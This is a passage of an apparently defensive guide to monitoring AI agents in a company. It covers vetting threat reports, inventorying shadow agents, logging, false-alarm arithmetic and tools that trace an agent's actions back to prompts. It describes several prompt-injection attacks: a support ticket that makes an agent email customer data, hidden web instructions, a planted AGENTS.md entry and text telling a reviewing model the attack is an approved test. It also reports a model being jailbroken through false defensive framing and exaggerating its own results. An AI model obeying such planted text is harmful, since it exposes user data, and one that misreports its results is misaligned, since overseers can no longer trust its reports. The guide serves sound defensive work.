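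The company with 200 agents could sensibly run an automatic daily check of vulnerability databases against its software list, look at a few research blogs each week, and review ATLAS after each monthly release. Koi found the postmark-mcp backdoor eight days after its release, but a team that read reports only once a month could have left it running for weeks after the warning. The OWASP lists are more useful at the yearly review, when the company can check whether its plan leaves out a whole category of risk.

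### Grading a claim before spending on it

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It also said the model often exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

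Security researchers questioned both the evidence and its importance. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for in their own records). He also thought existing detections would probably catch the open-source tools the attackers had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else did. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the AI's reported activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second, but the correction gave outsiders no new way to check the rest of the report.

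A planner can judge each claim in the account separately. Anthropic could see the requests made to its own model, so it is a strong source on whether someone used Claude for hacking, even though nobody else can inspect the records. It is a weaker source on who was behind the accounts because it did not publish the evidence for that judgement. The 80 to 90% figure is weaker still because it depends on what one counts. Choosing a target, for example, is one decision among thousands of operations, but it may matter more than most of them.

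Later evidence makes parts of the account easier to believe. Newer models have since completed long intrusions without help in AISI's simulated networks, and MITRE's entry on the Mexican breach describes a second case for defenders to study. But neither can confirm how much of the work AI did in 2025.

The next step is to ask which purchases depend on the doubtful part. The company can go ahead with faster patching and passkeys for administrators, which are worthwhile whether AI did 90% of the work or 30%. The value of a product marketed as recognising attacks by autonomous AI depends on such attacks being common and leaving traces that the company's present tools miss. Anthropic's report established neither, so the company could reasonably wait for published indicators or ask the seller to demonstrate the product on a recorded intrusion.

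The same approach works for smaller claims. Koi estimated that postmark-mcp exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, then guessed that a fifth were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, so the total is little more than a guess. But anyone with the package could read the malicious line of code, so a company using the package had good reason to remove it the same day, whatever the total was.

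### One report at the company with 200 agents

Suppose the company's security team reads about Deadbugz on 12 August 2026. There is strong evidence of how the attack works, because Fogel's team observed the server's behaviour and matched it to public code, but the evidence of harm is weak, since there are no known victims. This justifies a few days' work, but not an emergency response or a new product.

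To find out whether the attack applies, the team searches developers' laptops and code repositories for the server's name, its address and the hidden file mentioned in some of the proposed changes. It also has to check installed packages, because removing a package from a public registry does not uninstall it from anyone's computer. Koi made this point about postmark-mcp, whose developer deleted it from the registry after Koi contacted him.

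Even if the search finds nothing, the company's coding agents may still be open to the same technique from a different server. The team lists every agent that connects to an outside MCP server and checks whether its software requires new approval when a description changes. The team has to ask the vendor about the support agent. If the vendor says the agent uses only the vendor's own tools, the team can record the answer and concentrate on the laptops.

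The team then reproduces the technique without touching the attackers' server or running their files. It sets up a test computer that has no real credentials and can reach the internet only to use the model, then connects a coding agent to a small server of its own. After a few calls, that server changes a tool's description to include an instruction to open a dummy file. The team checks whether the software shows the change and whether the agent opens the file. It repeats the test several times because the agent may behave differently on each run. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing unfamiliar tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment like this one, before giving them access to real data. Deadbugz shows that a quick test of a new server is not enough, because anyone who stopped after two calls would have seen only the harmless descriptions.

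If the agent opens the dummy file, the simplest remedy is to remove outside servers that nobody needs. For the rest, the team can store a fingerprint of every description when it approves a server. If a description later changes, the team can block the server until someone reviews the change. Fogel recommends that companies that make agent software do the same. The Deadbugz server also changed the ready-made prompts it supplied, so the fingerprint has to cover those too. Honest developers also edit their descriptions. If 40 approved servers each change once a month, someone has to do 40 reviews a month, which is another reason to keep the list short.

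The team keeps the dummy server as a regression test and runs it whenever the model, the agent's software or the protocol version changes, varying the number of calls before the switch. A test fixed at three calls would cover Deadbugz but might miss a server that waits for ten. No test can try every possible delay, so the team should also check that the software compares the fingerprint each time it receives a description, a defence that works however long the server waits. Attackers may still look for a way around it, which requires a different kind of testing.

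Finally, the team writes a short record of the report, the quality of its evidence, the agents checked, the decision, and the person responsible for it. The team also notes what would reopen the matter, which for the support agent might be the vendor adding an outside MCP server. Rejected reports need the same note, because the next agent the company installs may have the access that the attack requires and the current agents lack.

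## Finding the agents and seeing what ordinary security tools record

To check a report such as the one on Deadbugz, the company with 200 agents needs a list of its agents and what each can reach. The list goes out of date as soon as an employee installs another agent without telling anyone. Security staff call the use of unapproved AI tools shadow AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the NCSC expects shadow AI to persist because employees adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them. The company therefore has to search for agents regularly, using several sources of evidence.

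### Where agents leave traces

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Process lists and installed software | Known products on laptops, and MCP servers running beside them | Home-made scripts, which look like any other script, and agents that run elsewhere |
| Outbound traffic | Connections to known model providers | Models that run on the laptop, unlisted services, and laptops outside the company network |
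| Access grants | Applications that someone has allowed to read mail, files or records | Agents that use a copied key or a person's open session |
| Billing | Model and cloud accounts the company pays for | Free services, personal subscriptions, and agents included in the price of other software |
| Code repositories | Agents that developers have built, and the MCP servers a project uses | Code that nobody has uploaded, and the vendor's code |

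*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares the traces two agents left on a Windows computer. Claude Code left a named program, a connection to Anthropic, the command shells it started, an editor extension, settings folders and a history of recent use. A short Python script that imitated Claude Code's behaviour left only a connection and a shell. The script appeared in a process list as python.exe, like every other Python program.

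To identify an agent, a detector has to know which service a program contacted as well as how the program behaved. An agent might contact a model provider and run commands. An ordinary installation script can produce the same pattern of processes and connections while contacting a website that supplies software packages. Canale and Soulis call such a script the agent's behavioural twin. A rule that uses only the pattern must either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

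The two researchers built a free detector on this principle and tested it on one workstation, running 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads five times each. The detector found each agent in most of its five runs and flagged none of the twins, all of which were flagged by two rules based only on behaviour. But the test was small and the researchers wrote both the detector and the agents, so a company should not expect the same results on its own laptops.

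The detector's main weakness was that it could miss agents that hadn't been active in the few minutes before a scan. It often identifies a service from the computer's record of recently looked-up internet names, and those entries expire within one to five minutes. An agent that worked on and off appeared in about one scan in three. If each hourly scan independently had that chance of finding the agent, eight scans would all miss it only about 4% of the time. But a script that runs for ten seconds each night would usually go undetected.

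An agent in a cloud account leaves no trace on a laptop. Administrators can list the agents on each cloud platform, but Akamai's *Agent Security*, which promotes a product covering several platforms, points out that each platform governs only its own agents. A company that uses Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore has three lists, and all three may omit an agent that a developer runs on an ordinary virtual machine. The monthly bill can help, because a charge for model use shows which account to investigate.

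Purchased software is harder to check because a vendor can add an agent to a product the company already uses. Nobody has to install anything, and the bill may not change. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026) warns about agent features that vendors switch on by default. After each major release, the company can review the product's settings and look for new access grants, the permissions an identity system records when someone connects one application to another. It can also require the vendor to announce new agent features in advance.

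An MCP server on a laptop usually runs as a separate process that the agent's software starts, and a settings file in the user's profile lists the server even when the agent is off. Some projects keep their own list of servers in the code repository. The detector that Canale and Soulis tested misses these lists because it reads only the profile, but searching the company's repositories for files named .mcp.json would find many of them. Request logs from servers the company runs may reveal unregistered agents. A tool on an outside server may have another agent behind it, which only that server's operator can confirm.

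A team can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two sources. Suppose process lists reveal 120 agents on laptops, the proxy's records reveal 100, and 80 appear in both. The proxy's records then include two thirds of the agents in the process lists. If they also include two thirds of all the agents, there are 150 in total, ten more than the two sources found together. The true total is probably higher, because a script that uses a model running on the laptop may be missing from both sources.

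### What the published numbers count

Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that one large company had approved only 300 agents but found 18,000 on its computers. The figure comes from a presentation in which CrowdStrike, a security company, introduced the product that found them.

A count like this depends on the unit. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a competing product, counts each combination of user, device and type of agent. By that rule, a developer with three coding tools on each of two laptops has six agents, and 3,000 such developers have 18,000. If the approved list counts products instead, the gap between the two numbers is a poor measure of how much unapproved software is in use. The company with 200 agents should choose a unit before it compares its list with anyone else's, or with last year's.

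The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of enterprises surveyed had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about. The Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry group, announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". This claim is broader than the finding, because some of the workflows may involve no agent and a discovered agent is no longer unknown.

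The survey collected 418 responses online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be an invitation to the same survey, offered a prize draw for five minutes' work. The respondents therefore probably chose to take part, so their answers are a poor basis for estimating a share of all enterprises.

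A company that looks harder finds more agents it did not know about, so the 82% who found unexpected agents are compatible with the 68% who reported high visibility of their agents. The alliance sees a contradiction between the two figures. The survey is more useful as a guide to where to search. Respondents most often found unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting (51%) and on language model platforms (47%), followed by purchased software with built-in automation and developer-created workflows (40% each). A company that searches only for installed products would miss many of these.

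### Shared keys and borrowed accounts

A company can find an agent and still not know which actions it took. Suppose three agents use the same key to read a customer database. The database records the account that belongs to the key, so all three appear under one name. An investigator who finds a suspicious download can't tell from the log which agent made it. Cancelling the key stops that agent, but also the other two.

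When a coding agent uploads a change with a developer's login, the repository records the developer's name. Someone reading that record can't tell whether the developer typed the change, asked the agent for it, or knew nothing about it. Extra login checks don't help because the developer passed them before the agent started work.

Both arrangements are common among the organisations surveyed in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance report. Of the 228 IT and security professionals who answered online in January 2026, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts and 31% said agents acted under a person's identity. Only 36% said agents had their own identities. The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several arrangements. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped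 write its questions.

Baron's summary says that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents' actions from people's. The detailed results show that 68% could not do so "very clearly", so that figure includes organisations that could do it fairly well. In addition, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, although only 25% agreed strongly. These answers suggest that attribution is often uncertain, but they don't show that two thirds of organisations cannot tell agents from people at all.

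A separate identity gives each agent its own account and credentials. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that security teams know which agent is acting, whom it represents, which systems it can reach and what it may do there. With that information, a log entry can read "coding agent 14, for developer Y" instead of only the developer's name. The company can also remove one permission or disable one agent without affecting the rest. Alerts are also easier to write because the company can compare each agent's activity with its own job.

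However, a separate identity only shows which account acted. It doesn't show whether the agent was following a planted instruction, and anyone who steals the agent's key appears in the logs as the agent.

Separate identities also take work to set up. Of Baron's respondents, 23% said setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days, and 20% said four to ten. At two days each, the company's 200 agents would need 400 working days. The company could start with agents that combine untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out, such as the support agent. The list of identities also needs an end date for each agent, because a forgotten agent can keep a working key. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that only 21% of respondents in the Token survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

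### One email in six sets of records

Suppose the support ticket with hidden instructions arrives at 2:14 a.m. and the agent follows them. It looks up 40 other customers in the customer database and sends their details out in one email. The company controls the database and the mail service, which are both cloud services, but the agent runs on the vendor's servers.

The company's EDR has no record of the event because it runs only on the company's own computers. The vendor may have EDR on its servers, but it would only record the support program making its usual connections.

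The **network proxy** has no record either, because the vendor's servers contact the database and the mail service directly and the traffic never crosses the company's network. If the database were in the company's own building, a gateway in front of it could record the 40 lookups, but they would still arrive from the vendor's normal address with a valid key.

**Identity logs** may record that the agent's account renewed its access shortly before the lookups, as it does throughout the day. There was no failed login or unfamiliar location. If the agent was still using access it had obtained earlier, the log may contain no new entry.

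**Data loss prevention.** The company has a better chance of catching the email here, because DLP can inspect email leaving its mail service. A rule that looks for payment card numbers would miss this email, which contains none. A rule that looks for names, addresses and order numbers would also flag the emails the support agent sends to customers every day. A rule that counts the customers in each message might catch this email, but an attacker who expects that rule can ask for 40 separate emails.

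**The vendor's audit log** is the most useful record, if the company can get it. A detailed log would list the ticket, the 40 lookups and the email, each as a permitted action that succeeded. A less detailed log may record only logins and changes to settings. TechInformed reports that joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tells operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions, actions, and changes of identity and privilege. The company has to negotiate for these records in the contract, including how quickly they arrive and how long the vendor keeps them.

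A SIEM can search only the logs other systems send it. In the identity and mail logs, an analyst finds a valid account and a delivered email. If the SIEM also receives the vendor's detailed log, a rule can check whether the email went to the customer who owns the ticket and how many other customers the agent looked up while handling it. This ticket differs from ordinary work on both points. The rule would still not show which words in the ticket caused the email, and linking prompts to system events requires further records.

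The company could therefore have most of the evidence and still receive no alert. The recipient check is probably the better of the two comparisons to build first, because it needs only the ticket number, the customer's recorded address and the destination of the email, and it works even if the attacker splits the data across many messages.

### Why baselines for people fit agents poorly

Many security products learn what is normal for each user and raise an alert when that user's behavior changes. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, by an executive at Exabeam, which sells this kind of monitoring, explains why the method fits agents poorly. Employees usually work regular hours, use the same few applications and log in from familiar places. An agent may legitimately work all night and call dozens of services within seconds. A login at three in the morning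 might be a reason to phone an employee, but it is normal for a support agent that answers tickets around the clock.

The article recommends giving each agent its own baseline. This should work best for agents with narrow jobs. For example, the support agent would stand out if it connected to the payroll system. A coding agent's work varies much more. It may edit a website on Monday and test a database on Tuesday, and a baseline broad enough to allow both will also allow many harmful actions.

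Baselines also change without an attack. A new model may complete a task with half as many tool calls, or use a tool that the previous model didn't use. The team then has to relearn what is normal, and if an attacker is already active at that point, the product may include the attacker's activity in the new baseline. Even a stable baseline might not catch the support ticket, since one more email barely changes the behaviour of an agent that sends hundreds a day.

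### How many alarms a team can check

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and a detection rule wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That is 100 false alarms a day, or 700 a week. If one action a week is harmful and the rule catches 90% of harmful actions, it produces an average of 0.9 true alarms a week. The team would have to check about 780 false alarms for each true one.

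At ten minutes each, the false alarms take about 117 hours a week to check, or almost three people's working time. Even if the rule caught every harmful action, there would still be 700 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead would reduce the ratio to about 78 to one.

The ratio is poor because harmful actions are rare, so a rule that checks fewer harmless actions can do much better. Suppose the support agent sends 500 emails a day and the week's harmful action is one of them. A rule with the same error rates that checks only those emails would raise 3.5 false alarms a week, or about four for each true one. That rule wouldn't cover the company's coding agents, so the company would need other narrow rules for them.

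Real alarms are less evenly spread than in this invented example. A software update might cause 300 false alarms in an hour, and an analyst who finds the cause can close them together. An attack may also take several steps, which gives the company more than one chance to notice it. This helps the defenders, but investigating every unusual action by 200 agents is still impractical. When a vendor advertises a 90% detection rate, the company should ask for the false alarm rate and how much of the activity in the test was ordinary.

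### Are existing tools blind?

Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) argues that traditional security tools often miss what AI agents do. It promotes a new kind of endpoint product to monitor them, but presents no test results. The title is right about the support ticket, because the company's EDR cannot record what happens on a vendor's servers, but a new product on the company's laptops would not record it either.

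On laptops, EDR records the programs that a coding agent starts, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. Canale and Soulis describe how Microsoft Defender now identifies several named agents from their running processes. They also suggest a rule for ordinary logging tools that flags any program that looks up a model provider and then starts a shell. They did not test the rule, but it could catch a short-lived script that an hourly scan would miss. It would also flag approved coding agents, so the company would have to compare the results with its inventory.

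Elastic, whose products include both EDR and a SIEM, makes a more detailed argument for existing tools. Using public accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, it matched each stage to detection rules it already sold. In that intrusion, OpenAI's models got a data-processing program to run their code, collected passwords and keys, and moved between groups of machines. Elastic's rules, which don't require a record of what the models intended, cover a data-processing program that starts a shell, a process that searches for keys, and requests that list the secrets stored in a cluster of machines.

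However, Elastic's mapping is not a detection test, because its staff chose the rules after learning what the attackers had done, and a large collection of rules will usually contain something that matches each stage. The mapping does not show how soon an alert would have appeared, or how many false alerts would have come with it. Elastic also replayed the intrusion through its alert-grouping tool, but it used public information and mock data, and it does not claim complete coverage. A fair test would run rules chosen in advance on recordings of both an intrusion and several weeks of ordinary work, and count the missed steps and false alarms.

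Elastic's advice is still useful without such a test. Elastic warns that an attacker's commands may appear under a legitimate service account, so a trusted account or program is a poor reason to ignore an alert. It recommends keeping alerts on for stolen credentials and unusual destinations, even when an approved agent triggers them. The coding agents on the company's laptops could trigger such alerts if a planted instruction made them search for keys. The support agent needed neither a shell nor a stolen key, so most of Elastic's rules would not have matched its activity.

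The company can find out what its tools record by running a harmless test. It asks the vendor for a test copy of the support agent, fills the database with invented customers, and submits a ticket asking the agent to email their details to an address the company controls. If the agent ignores the ticket, an employee can get it to send the same email with an ordinary request. The team then checks every log for the database lookups and the email. It should note which alerts appeared without anyone searching for them, because nobody will be searching the logs during an overnight attack.

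## Tracing an action back to the instruction that caused it

The company's logs of the support agent's database lookups and email look the same whether a malicious ticket or an employee's request caused those actions, but the company's next step depends on the cause. If a ticket caused the email, someone has to search for other tickets with similar text, but if an employee asked for it, that search wastes time and the company should talk to the employee.

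*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same semantic gap on a developer's computer. A coding agent that is tidying up some code searches the web for documentation, reads a page with hidden instructions, and adds a backdoor to the code. The agent framework records that a script ran successfully, and the operating system records that a shell wrote to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the web page changed what the agent was doing.

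A team can record an agent's activity inside the framework, in the operating system, or at both levels with some way of linking the two.

### Inside the agent framework

The framework builds every prompt and runs every tool call, so it is the easiest place to record what an agent read and what it asked for. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for telemetry, publishes conventions for these records. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Spans from the same request share an identifier and together form a trace. For the support ticket, a trace could hold one span for the agent's run, one for each call to the model and one for each tool call.

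OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the conversation, the model, and the agent's identifier, name and version. A framework that follows the conventions doesn't record the messages themselves unless someone opts in. With the default settings, the company could learn that the support agent called its email tool at 2:14 a.m., but not what the ticket said.

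That omission matters because, as *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) argues, attacks through MCP mainly change the content of tool calls and leave the surrounding metadata unchanged. For example, an agent uses the same tool to email an attacker as it does to email a customer.

A company that doesn't want full prompts in its logs can store a short preview or a hash of each prompt instead. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes spans that can hold either. An investigator who still has the original text can use the hash to confirm that the model received it, but can't recover deleted text from the hash. A hash of each document is more useful than one of the whole prompt, because the prompt also contains the conversation so far and changes at every step.

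The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep using the older names by default, so a company with two frameworks may receive the same information under two names. A SIEM rule that checks only the new field would miss agents that still use the old one, without producing an error. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of 21 August.

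A more basic weakness of framework records is that they contain only what the agent's own software reports. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a tool call requesting a shell command does not prove that the command ran. The command may also start other programs, whose actions the framework does not record.

### In the operating system

Programs open files, start other programs and make network connections by sending requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Falco and Tracee are open-source security tools that record these calls. They capture calls from the agent and from any programs it starts, even if the agent's software reports nothing.

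A system call contains no trace of the prompt that led to it. Zheng and colleagues note that, to a tool that monitors only system calls, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a compromised agent writing a malicious program.

### How AgentSight links the two

AgentSight records at both levels without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to events inside a running system. The kernel checks each program before loading it to make sure it will finish and will not corrupt memory.

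AgentSight first collects the text that passes between the agent and its model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches to the encryption library's send and receive functions and copies each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption.

A second eBPF program records new processes, opened files and network connections. It builds a process tree containing the agent and every program that the agent or its descendants start. The eBPF code, which runs in the kernel, discards events from outside this tree to limit the volume of data.

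AgentSight then uses three clues to link model responses to system events. The event has to come from the agent's process tree, and it should occur within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response. AgentSight also checks whether the response and the system call share a file name, web address or command. If a response contains a command to contact a certain address, and a process descended from the agent connects to that address 200 milliseconds later, the response and the connection are probably linked.

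Finally, AgentSight gives the linked events to a second language model and tells it to act as a security analyst. That model writes an assessment with a confidence score. The review can explain an attack, but because it runs separately from the agent, it may finish after the data has been stolen.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose README file directed it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent a file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the chain from the web page to the upload. The second model gave a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. The merging is useful in itself, because an analyst could read 37 events in a few minutes. But this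 was only one attack, and the paper does not report how often the second model would flag ordinary work.

AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when it explored a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote scripts and 0.4% when it compiled a project. The paper's headline figure of "less than 3%" is the average of the three. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without. In the script-writing task, the difference was 1.1 seconds out of about 23, which a slow reply from the model provider could explain.

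The claim that the three clues together "definitively establish" what caused an action is too strong. If two agents run similar commands within the same half second, the clues may fit both. A script that assembles a web address from pieces would defeat the text comparison.

Wong and Chen tested a related weakness in their tool, ExecWeave, which links a command to a process only when exactly one recorded process fits. The tool correctly made no link when several fitted. But when the researchers removed the true process from the record and left a similar one, the tool could link the command to the wrong process. An investigator who trusted that link might blame one agent for another's action, so a tracing tool should mark inferred links as inferred, as ExecWeave does.

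### Actions that happen after the agent has exited

An agent can also write a file that another program uses hours later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who asks an agent to install an hourly job that gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The agent writes a script, adds it to the schedule of cron, the standard Linux job scheduler, and exits. An hour later, cron starts the script. AgentSight cannot link the running script to the agent, because cron is not a descendant of the agent and an hour is far outside AgentSight's half-second window.

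AgentLoupe also uses eBPF and reads model traffic at the encryption library, but it doesn't rely on timing. When it detects a new prompt, it numbers the interaction and labels the part of the agent that sent the prompt with that number. Any process that the agent starts inherits the label. AgentLoupe also labels any file that a labelled process writes, and a process that later opens or runs the file receives the label. It treats sockets, the endpoints of network connections, similarly. The label remains on the file after the agent exits, so when cron opens the script, the cron process receives the number of the interaction that produced the script.

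Labels can spread too far. For example, a backup program that opens every file in a folder could pick up an agent's label and pass it to everything the program writes. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number at each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. It also blocks some transfers between sessions, and users can exclude programs or set labels to expire.

Bao and colleagues report two case studies. In the cron attack, AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five model interactions and preserved the path from the attacker's request to the script's network connection. In the second case, one session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads when it starts. A later session received an ordinary request and ran the planted command, which only printed a word. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions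 through the file. An investigator needs this kind of link after memory poisoning, because the session that does the damage may contain nothing suspicious except a file the agent has read many times before.

The researchers set up the attacks in both cases themselves. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, which is convincing for an hour's delay, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They also state that they have not measured AgentLoupe's false positive and false negative rates. Without those rates, an investigator cannot know how much to trust a link that AgentLoupe reports, or what to conclude when it reports none.

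AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code by 4.5% when exploring a repository, 8.0% when writing code and 7.7% when compiling, averaged over five runs each. On the same computer, AgentSight slowed it by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. AgentSight's average of 2.9% matches the original paper, but the figures for individual tasks differ a good deal, as expected with so few runs.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that labels on files work. Its tool follows labels between processes and files but doesn't read prompts. In a prepared test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program later read. The tool reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the tool and two types of processor, and slowed a demanding workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. The researchers knew the right answer in advance, so the result shows that the labels follow their rules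 reliably, but not how well they would work on an unfamiliar attack.

Cui and colleagues also warn that their labels disappear when the computer restarts and may disappear when it runs short of memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, and Bao and colleagues don't report testing whether they survive a restart. A cron job does survive, so an attacker who creates one may only have to wait for a restart to erase the labels. A company that uses such a tool should copy the links to a separate log as they form.

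### Do system boundaries change more slowly?

Zheng and colleagues argue that a team should record agent activity at the boundaries of the system because system calls and network protocols change far more slowly than agent frameworks. If they are right, this is a strong reason to choose a tool that records there for a defence that has to last several years.

A rule that records which program opened a file of access keys should outlast one that depends on a field in OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions, because operating system interfaces have been more stable than agent frameworks. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, note that POSIX, the standard behind most Unix-like systems, supported thirty years of software development without being replaced. They count dozens of agent frameworks and protocols, with no agreement on the basic parts.

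Besides system calls, AgentSight and AgentLoupe need to find particular functions in an encryption library, such as OpenSSL or Google's BoringSSL, to read prompts. If an agent's developer switches to an unsupported library, or builds one into the program in a way that hides those functions, the tool still records files and processes but can't read the text. AgentLoupe also recognises prompts by markers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, which either company can change.

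Operating systems gain new features too. Agent-Warden does not record file access through io_uring, a newer Linux method for reading and writing, or through memory-mapped files. An attacker who knows this can use either method to access files without being recorded.

The practical evidence is limited but mildly encouraging. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on version 1.0.62 of Claude Code, and Bao and colleagues later ran it with version 2.1.150. Bao and colleagues reported only how long the tasks took, so their results don't show whether AgentSight still captured every prompt. A company can check this after each update by giving the agent a harmless request containing an unusual phrase and searching AgentSight's records for that phrase.

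### Where these methods fall short

The company can't install an eBPF tool on the vendor's servers, so it still depends on the vendor's log for the support agent. Wong and Chen describe a similar limit for remote MCP servers. Local records can show that an agent called the server, but not what the server did next.

Many developers use laptops that run Windows or macOS, but researchers have tested both eBPF tools only on Linux. ExecWeave has a version for all three systems, but that version takes repeated snapshots of the running processes and can miss any that start and end between snapshots. With snapshots half a second apart, it missed all 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It also made the test jobs take 62% to 409% longer, and Wong and Chen measured it only on Linux. EDR that records each process as it starts, together with the coding agents' own logs, is probably a better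 source for these laptops.

Full records also create a target for attackers. A prompt from a coding agent may contain source code, passwords and customer data, and a tool that copies text before encryption stores all of it in readable form. The company should restrict who can read these records, delete them on a schedule and remove known types of secrets before storage. It should also send the records promptly to a separate system. Wong and Chen warn that a tampering check gives little protection if an attacker can alter both the records and the check.

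The reviewing model can itself be attacked, because it has to read the hostile text that caused an attack in order to explain it. An attacker can include a sentence in that text telling any reviewer that the activity is an approved test. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) cites published attacks on models that act as judges. The company can limit the damage by giving the reviewer no tools and letting it raise alerts but never dismiss them. If the reviewer runs on an outside provider's servers, the company is also sending its most sensitive records there.

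### Larger evaluations

Researchers still lack a large test of links between prompts and system events. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs the dependencies between an agent's steps from its logs, reports that no benchmarks with known correct answers existed for judging such reconstructions.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark for part of the problem, with 1,396 questions about the recorded histories of agents in simulated tasks. A question might ask which policy justified a cancellation, where the agent got a reservation number, or what led to an unsafe action. The system being tested has to find the step where the answer originated and the later steps that carried it forward.

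Their own method shows small language models the action an agent took and an alternative without the detail in question. It then measures which parts of the agent's history most affect the models' choice between the two. When three small models disagree about the source, another model chooses among their leading candidates. On 1,041 questions not used for tuning, this method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tested. Newer models may do better.

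An investigator who relied on the best system would therefore start in the wrong place about one time in three. Recovering the whole path was harder, and both the method and Claude found exactly the right set of intermediate steps for only about 30% of the questions. The conditions were also favourable, because every history was complete and each question had one annotated source. Liu and colleagues say their results describe what is visible in the history and don't prove what happened inside the model. An automated answer is a reasonable place to start an investigation, but someone should read the original text before the company disciplines an employee or blames a vendor.

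Some larger studies test whether a tool can detect attacks, not whether it can trace them, and their headline numbers can be misleading. *ShieldNet* (2026) reports a "success rate" of 100% over 19,937 combinations of server, tool and attack technique, but success in that table means that the detector gave a valid answer without crashing, whether or not the answer was right. The study of MCP traffic found that when researchers divide recorded sessions at random between training and testing, the same tasks appear in both, so a detector can score well by recognising the task. This inflated one common accuracy score by up to 25.8 percentage points compared with testing on new tasks. A company should ask a vendor whether its test included tasks that the product had never encountered.

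### A minimum record for each action

The company can make investigations much easier by recording a few facts when an agent acts. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026) recommends recording the agent's identity and permissions, along with why an action was allowed, what the agent read beforehand, and how its steps fit together. The table turns this advice into seven fields, using the malicious support ticket as an example.

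| Field | What to record | Entry for the support ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own identity, software version and model | The support agent, with the vendor's version number |
| User | The person or event it was working for | The customer account that opened the ticket |
| Instruction source | Each outside text in the prompt, with its origin, time and hash | The ticket's number and hash, and the 40 customer records |
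| Tool | The tool and the server that provides it | The email tool |
| Arguments | The values the agent supplied | The recipient's address and a hash of the message |
| Authority | The permission, the version of the policy and any human approval | Permission to email customers, with no human approval |
| Result | What the receiving system reports | The mail service's message number and delivery status |

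Each record also needs a timestamp and the identifier of the step before it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a log gives the order of events, but tracing which events depended on which requires links between them.

The instruction source is the hardest field to fill in. Goli would also record whether each input influenced the decision, but the benchmark results suggest nobody can do that reliably yet. The framework can instead list everything in the model's prompt and leave an investigator to decide which text mattered. It should not rely on the model's own explanation, which may be misleading if the model has followed a planted instruction.

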